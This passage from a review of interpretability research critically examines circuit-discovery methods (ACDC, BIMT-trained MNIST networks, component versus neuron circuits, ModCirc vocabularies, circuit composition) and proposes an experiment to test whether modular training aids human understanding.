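Search time also matters less than it used to. Newer methods estimate the effect of every edge at once by multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by a gradient. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates are less accurate than actual patching, but with these methods, explaining a circuit takes longer than finding it.

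ACDC can also return the wrong circuit. It tests each edge only by how much its removal raises the divergence of the remaining graph, so small losses can add up. With τ = 0.01, ACDC could remove 100 edges where each removal raises the divergence by 0.009, for a total of 0.9. If two edges carry the same signal, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other still carries the signal, and then keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order of testing changed the result.

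This is a particular concern if a network's clusters duplicate each other, as the clusters in the modular version of GPT-2 may. ACDC could then keep one cluster and discard the rest, which would make the circuit look small even though the model uses all of them.

Results also depend on what replaces the original activations. On two small transformers with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it used corrupted activations but recovered the circuit perfectly when it used zeros. Comparisons of modular and ordinary networks should therefore use the same kind of patching for both, and preferably more than one kind.

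### Circuits in digit classifiers

Nainani compared five ways of training a fully connected network on the MNIST digits: with no penalty, with an L1 penalty, with L1 and neuron swaps, with L1 and a penalty on connection length, and with all three, which is full BIMT (brain-inspired modular training). He then looked for a circuit that detects circles and another that detects straight lines.

For circles, the clean input was an 8 with a 3 as the corrupted input, or a 6 with a 5, since these pairs differ mainly in whether a loop is closed. The procedure copied one neuron's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how close the outputs came to those for the clean digit. The neurons in each layer that brought the outputs closest formed the circuit. The study builds on ACDC but tested neurons rather than edges.

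| Training | Output difference, circles | Output difference, lines | Search time, circles | Search time, lines | Circuit sparsity, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 s | 86.5 s | 0.864 |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 s | 86.1 s | 0.955 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 94.8 s | 86.9 s | 0.963 |
| L1 and length cost | 1.80 | 1.47 | 94.3 s | 86.5 s | 0.982 |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 s | 84.5 s | 0.986 |

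BIMT has the best value in every column, but most of the improvement in the output difference comes from the L1 penalty alone. On straight lines, BIMT and L1 are too close to tell apart. On circles, BIMT has a clearer lead, although its circuit classified only slightly more of the 3s and 8s correctly (97.0%, compared with 96.1% for the L1 circuit). The output difference also depends on the scale of a network's outputs, so doubling all the outputs would double the difference for an equally good circuit.

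The L1 + swaps row gives a rough idea of how much chance affects these numbers. Swaps change only the layout under a plain L1 penalty, so this row should match the L1 row, but it is 0.39 better on circles and 0.31 worse on lines. BIMT beats L1 by 1.07 on circles, well above these differences, and by 0.05 on lines, well below them.

The search took only about 2% less time than in the network trained without a penalty. Nainani attributes this to a smaller search space, but a procedure that visits every neuron gains little from missing links. The BIMT network also took 1.7% longer than the L1 network to classify images, although networks of the same size should need the same number of multiplications. Differences this small may therefore come from the software. Training with swaps also needed almost 1.5 times as much memory and took much longer.

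The sparser circuits are a more useful result because a reader has fewer links to follow. But if the procedure kept the same number of neurons in every network, the difference in sparsity mostly reflects links that training had already removed. It doesn't show that the search found the relevant neurons more accurately.

The study trained one network per method. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the images, so they don't cover variation between training runs. It also used only one dataset and one simple architecture, so it can't show whether BIMT would help with a language model.

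The circuits also may not detect circles. A neuron that responds to ink on the left side of the picture would also distinguish an 8 from a 3. Testing the same circuit on 0 and 9, which contain circles but weren't in the pairs, would be a better check. Nainani also suggests that modular training may leave so few neurons that each has to respond to several unrelated things. In that case, a smaller circuit could be harder to describe.

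### Finding a hidden slope

Researchers can follow a probe with ablation or patching to find out whether a network uses the information the probe detects. The small transformer that Liu and colleagues trained with BIMT to predict wx from x₁, wx₁ and x illustrates why both the probe and the follow-up test are necessary. It has to compute the slope w, which varies between inputs and is never given directly.

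Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2022 that a linear probe can read the slope from a transformer's activations, but the slope was hard to trace to particular neurons because the direction a probe finds may involve every dimension of the residual stream. Using plots of the sparse network, Liu and colleagues traced the slope to two pairs, neurons 8 and 9 and neurons 11 and 19. The sparse network's loss was about 2.5 times that of an ordinary one, but still only 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

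Like a probe, the plots of these neurons show that someone could estimate the slope from a pair of them, but not that the network does so. For example, one neuron might encode x and the other the final answer, wx. Dividing the second by the first would give w, even though the network would no longer need w.

Patching could distinguish these cases. Suppose the network receives a slope of 0.5 and x = 2, so the right answer is 1. We replace the activations of neurons 8 and 9 with those from another run, where the slope is 1 and x = 3, so the right answer is 3.

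| What the pair contributes | Output after the exchange |
|---|---|
| The slope | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| The finished answer | 3 |
| Nothing | 1 |

An output of 1 could also mean that neurons 11 and 19 hold the slope too and can replace the first pair. Exchanging both pairs together would test this. For this transformer, Liu and colleagues report only the relationship between the neurons and the slope.

Modular training makes such tests much more manageable. Four neurons form only 15 possible groups to exchange, so a researcher can try them all, whereas the full 32 dimensions form more than four billion.

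But sparse training may also make the information harder to read. Because the pairs encode the slope nonlinearly, a linear probe could fail to detect it. The neurons that encode the slope can also differ between networks. When the team trained a network on numbers that could be close to zero, where estimating the slope means dividing by a very small number, neurons 9, 13 and 23 tracked the slope instead.

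### Whole components or single neurons

The results of circuit discovery depend heavily on the size of the parts that make up a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. It did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons.

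For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated the importance of every part and kept the top 10%. The parts selected in at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit. They measured consistency as the share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they removed circuits and tested the model on new examples:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits

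The table shows results for two ways of estimating importance, called EAP-IG and RelP.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median) | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

When circuits are made of large parts, every example of a task uses nearly the same circuit, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Removing a circuit made of neurons does damage that is specific to its task, but different examples of the task mostly use different neurons.

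Circuits made of heads and MLP layers overlap partly because the models have few MLP layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the models, each example's circuit contains about 23 of the 234 heads and MLP layers. In the EAP-IG circuits for the Gemma models, more than 90% of these parts were MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers, so two circuits with 22 each must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are.

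An MLP layer that the model needs for every task will pass a test of necessity on addition, but finding it doesn't explain how the model adds numbers. All six circuits studied in one Llama model shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task.

There were exceptions. Removing the parts found only in the addition circuit cut the model's accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Removing the neuron circuit for choosing the right name at the end of a sentence about two people made no difference to that task. The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

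### Modules as a middle-sized unit

A useful unit of analysis would be used in most examples of a task without being needed for everything else. Modules might have this property, because several neurons can do the same job on different inputs. Suppose two examples of addition each use 100 of a network's 10,000 neurons and have none in common. If both sets are spread across the same ten groups of 100 neurons, comparing groups shows a complete overlap that comparing neurons would miss.

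Grouping neurons can also make examples look consistent when the neurons they use are not. If we divide the 10,000 neurons at random into 20 groups of 500, an example that uses 100 random neurons will involve nearly all 20 groups. Every example of every task will then seem to use the same modules. Any test of modules as units should therefore compare them with random groups of the same size and measure specificity as well as consistency.

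Replacing neurons with another unit isn't enough by itself to make circuits specific and consistent. Li and Subramani repeated their tests on one model with sparse autoencoder features, which are supposed to be more meaningful than neurons. The resulting circuits were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The neurons that recur may be a better place to start. They make up 3.9% of an example's circuit, or about 900 neurons in a model with 230,000 MLP neurons. Removing them eliminated about half of the model's accuracy, beyond the effect of removing the same number of random neurons. If they also interact more with each other than with the rest of the network, they would form a module as well as a circuit.

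The modules that training methods produce are also candidates, but probably not equally good ones. Golechha and colleagues' clusters didn't specialise, so they would presumably behave like whole MLP layers. The groups of experts in EMO look more promising, since each group is enough for most of a subject and the groups differ between subjects. Researchers could apply the consistency and specificity tests to them directly.

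### A vocabulary of circuits

Some researchers look for reusable modules in models that nobody trained to be modular. In *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) proposed building a vocabulary of small circuits, each with a written description. When a new task uses a known circuit, researchers could reuse its description.

ModCirc finds a circuit for each of several tasks and keeps the pieces that appear in more than one. A neural network then divides these pieces into connected parts, with rewards for parts that are close together in the model and pass on information. Finally, a language model writes a description of each part from texts marked with that part's activation.

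In a medical language model with 8 billion parameters, circuits from this vocabulary appeared on average in 32% to 37% of the task circuits, compared with at most 21% for circuits from simpler methods. But a vocabulary is useful only if each circuit also has the same meaning in every task, and ModCirc's circuits were no more consistent than those from simpler methods. Its consistency score, the largest share of tasks in which a circuit's descriptions agree, was between 0.26 and 0.40. A circuit whose description differed in each of four tasks would still score 0.25.

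The learned division may also contribute little. In a test on one dataset, removing the reinforcement learning did not change reuse, which stayed at 0.34, and reduced consistency only from 0.33 to 0.31.

He et al. also built a vocabulary for GPT-2 small and applied it to two tasks with known circuits. The vocabulary recovered 23 of 25 parts of one circuit and 7 of 8 parts of the other. These figures measure only recall, so how meaningful they are depends on how many other parts the method selected. ModCirc keeps the ten most influential nodes in each layer, and GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer. If most of the selected nodes were heads, choosing ten heads per layer at random would recover about 21 of the 25 parts.

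The descriptions are also much vaguer than those researchers wrote by hand. ModCirc's label for one group of heads is "extracting and assessing contextual relevance", while researchers had earlier described these heads as copying names and suppressing the repeated one. Someone with only ModCirc's label couldn't predict which name the model would choose.

A high reuse score isn't enough to show that two tasks share a method. In an earlier study, researchers found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 medium shared 78% of their attention heads, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that circuits made of large components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions. To show that a shared circuit does a particular job, researchers would also have to find tasks that don't need it.

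### Combining two circuits

If circuits are reusable modules, putting two of them together might produce a new ability. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested this in *Circuit Compositions* on a small transformer that had learned ten ways to edit a string of symbols. For each operation, they searched for a small set of neuron activations that was enough to perform it with all other activations held at their average values. The circuits kept 13% to 39% of the activations.

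They then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation from either one. The "echo" operation repeats the last symbol, so AB becomes ABB. The circuit for repeating a whole string got 6% of the echo examples right, and the circuit for reversing a string got none. Combined, they got 78% right. Another operation moves the first symbol to the end. The reversal circuit got none of these examples right and the circuit for swapping the first and last symbols got 7%, while the two combined got 33%.

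The circuits don't combine like functions in a program. Repeating AB and then reversing the result gives BABA, whereas echoing AB gives ABB. The original model could already echo strings, so the larger circuit may have restored enough of the model to echo them again. Adding as many randomly chosen activations to the first circuit as the second circuit added would show how much of the gain comes from size alone.

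Combining circuits also damaged the original abilities. After the first combination, accuracy fell from 86% to 69% on repeating and from 96% to 10% on reversing. Independent modules shouldn't interfere this much, and Mondorf and colleagues claim only some degree of modularity. They suggest that the combination moves the first circuit's activations towards those of another operation.

Their comparison of individual circuits also suggests that circuits can overlap without sharing a function. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped by 36% to 42%, more than most pairs, but they mostly performed poorly on each other's tasks. The circuit for repeating a string could copy one 90% of the time, but the copying circuit couldn't repeat one at all.

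### An experiment that would isolate the benefit

To find out whether modularity itself makes networks easier to understand, researchers would need to compare networks that differ in little else. They would train one group without a penalty, one with an L1 penalty, and one with a penalty that also separates modules. The second and third groups should have the same number of non-zero weights, because many of the benefits reported so far could come from sparsity. All the networks should perform the task equally well, because a network might be easier to explain only because it does less. Matching performance might mean making the modular networks larger.

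Each group needs several networks trained from different starting points. This would be practical for small tasks, since Liu and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a laptop processor in two hours or less.

The researchers would choose the behaviours before training, then run the same discovery method on every network, with the same corrupted inputs and the same limit on lost accuracy. They should also check that each circuit is faithful, since pruning can return a small circuit that works differently from the full model.

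People who don't know how each network was trained would then get a fixed amount of time to study its circuit and write down how it works. A second group would use these descriptions to predict the full network's outputs on new inputs, including its mistakes, and its outputs after a named part is removed. The new inputs should include unusual ones, like the long lists that the bracket-counting model got wrong.

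If the modular networks had smaller circuits but people predicted their behaviour no better, modularity would have shortened the search for circuits without improving understanding. If the L1 networks did as well as the modular ones, the benefit would come from fewer connections. If people predicted the modular networks' behaviour better at equal sparsity and accuracy, that would be the first good evidence that separating a network's parts helps people understand the network.
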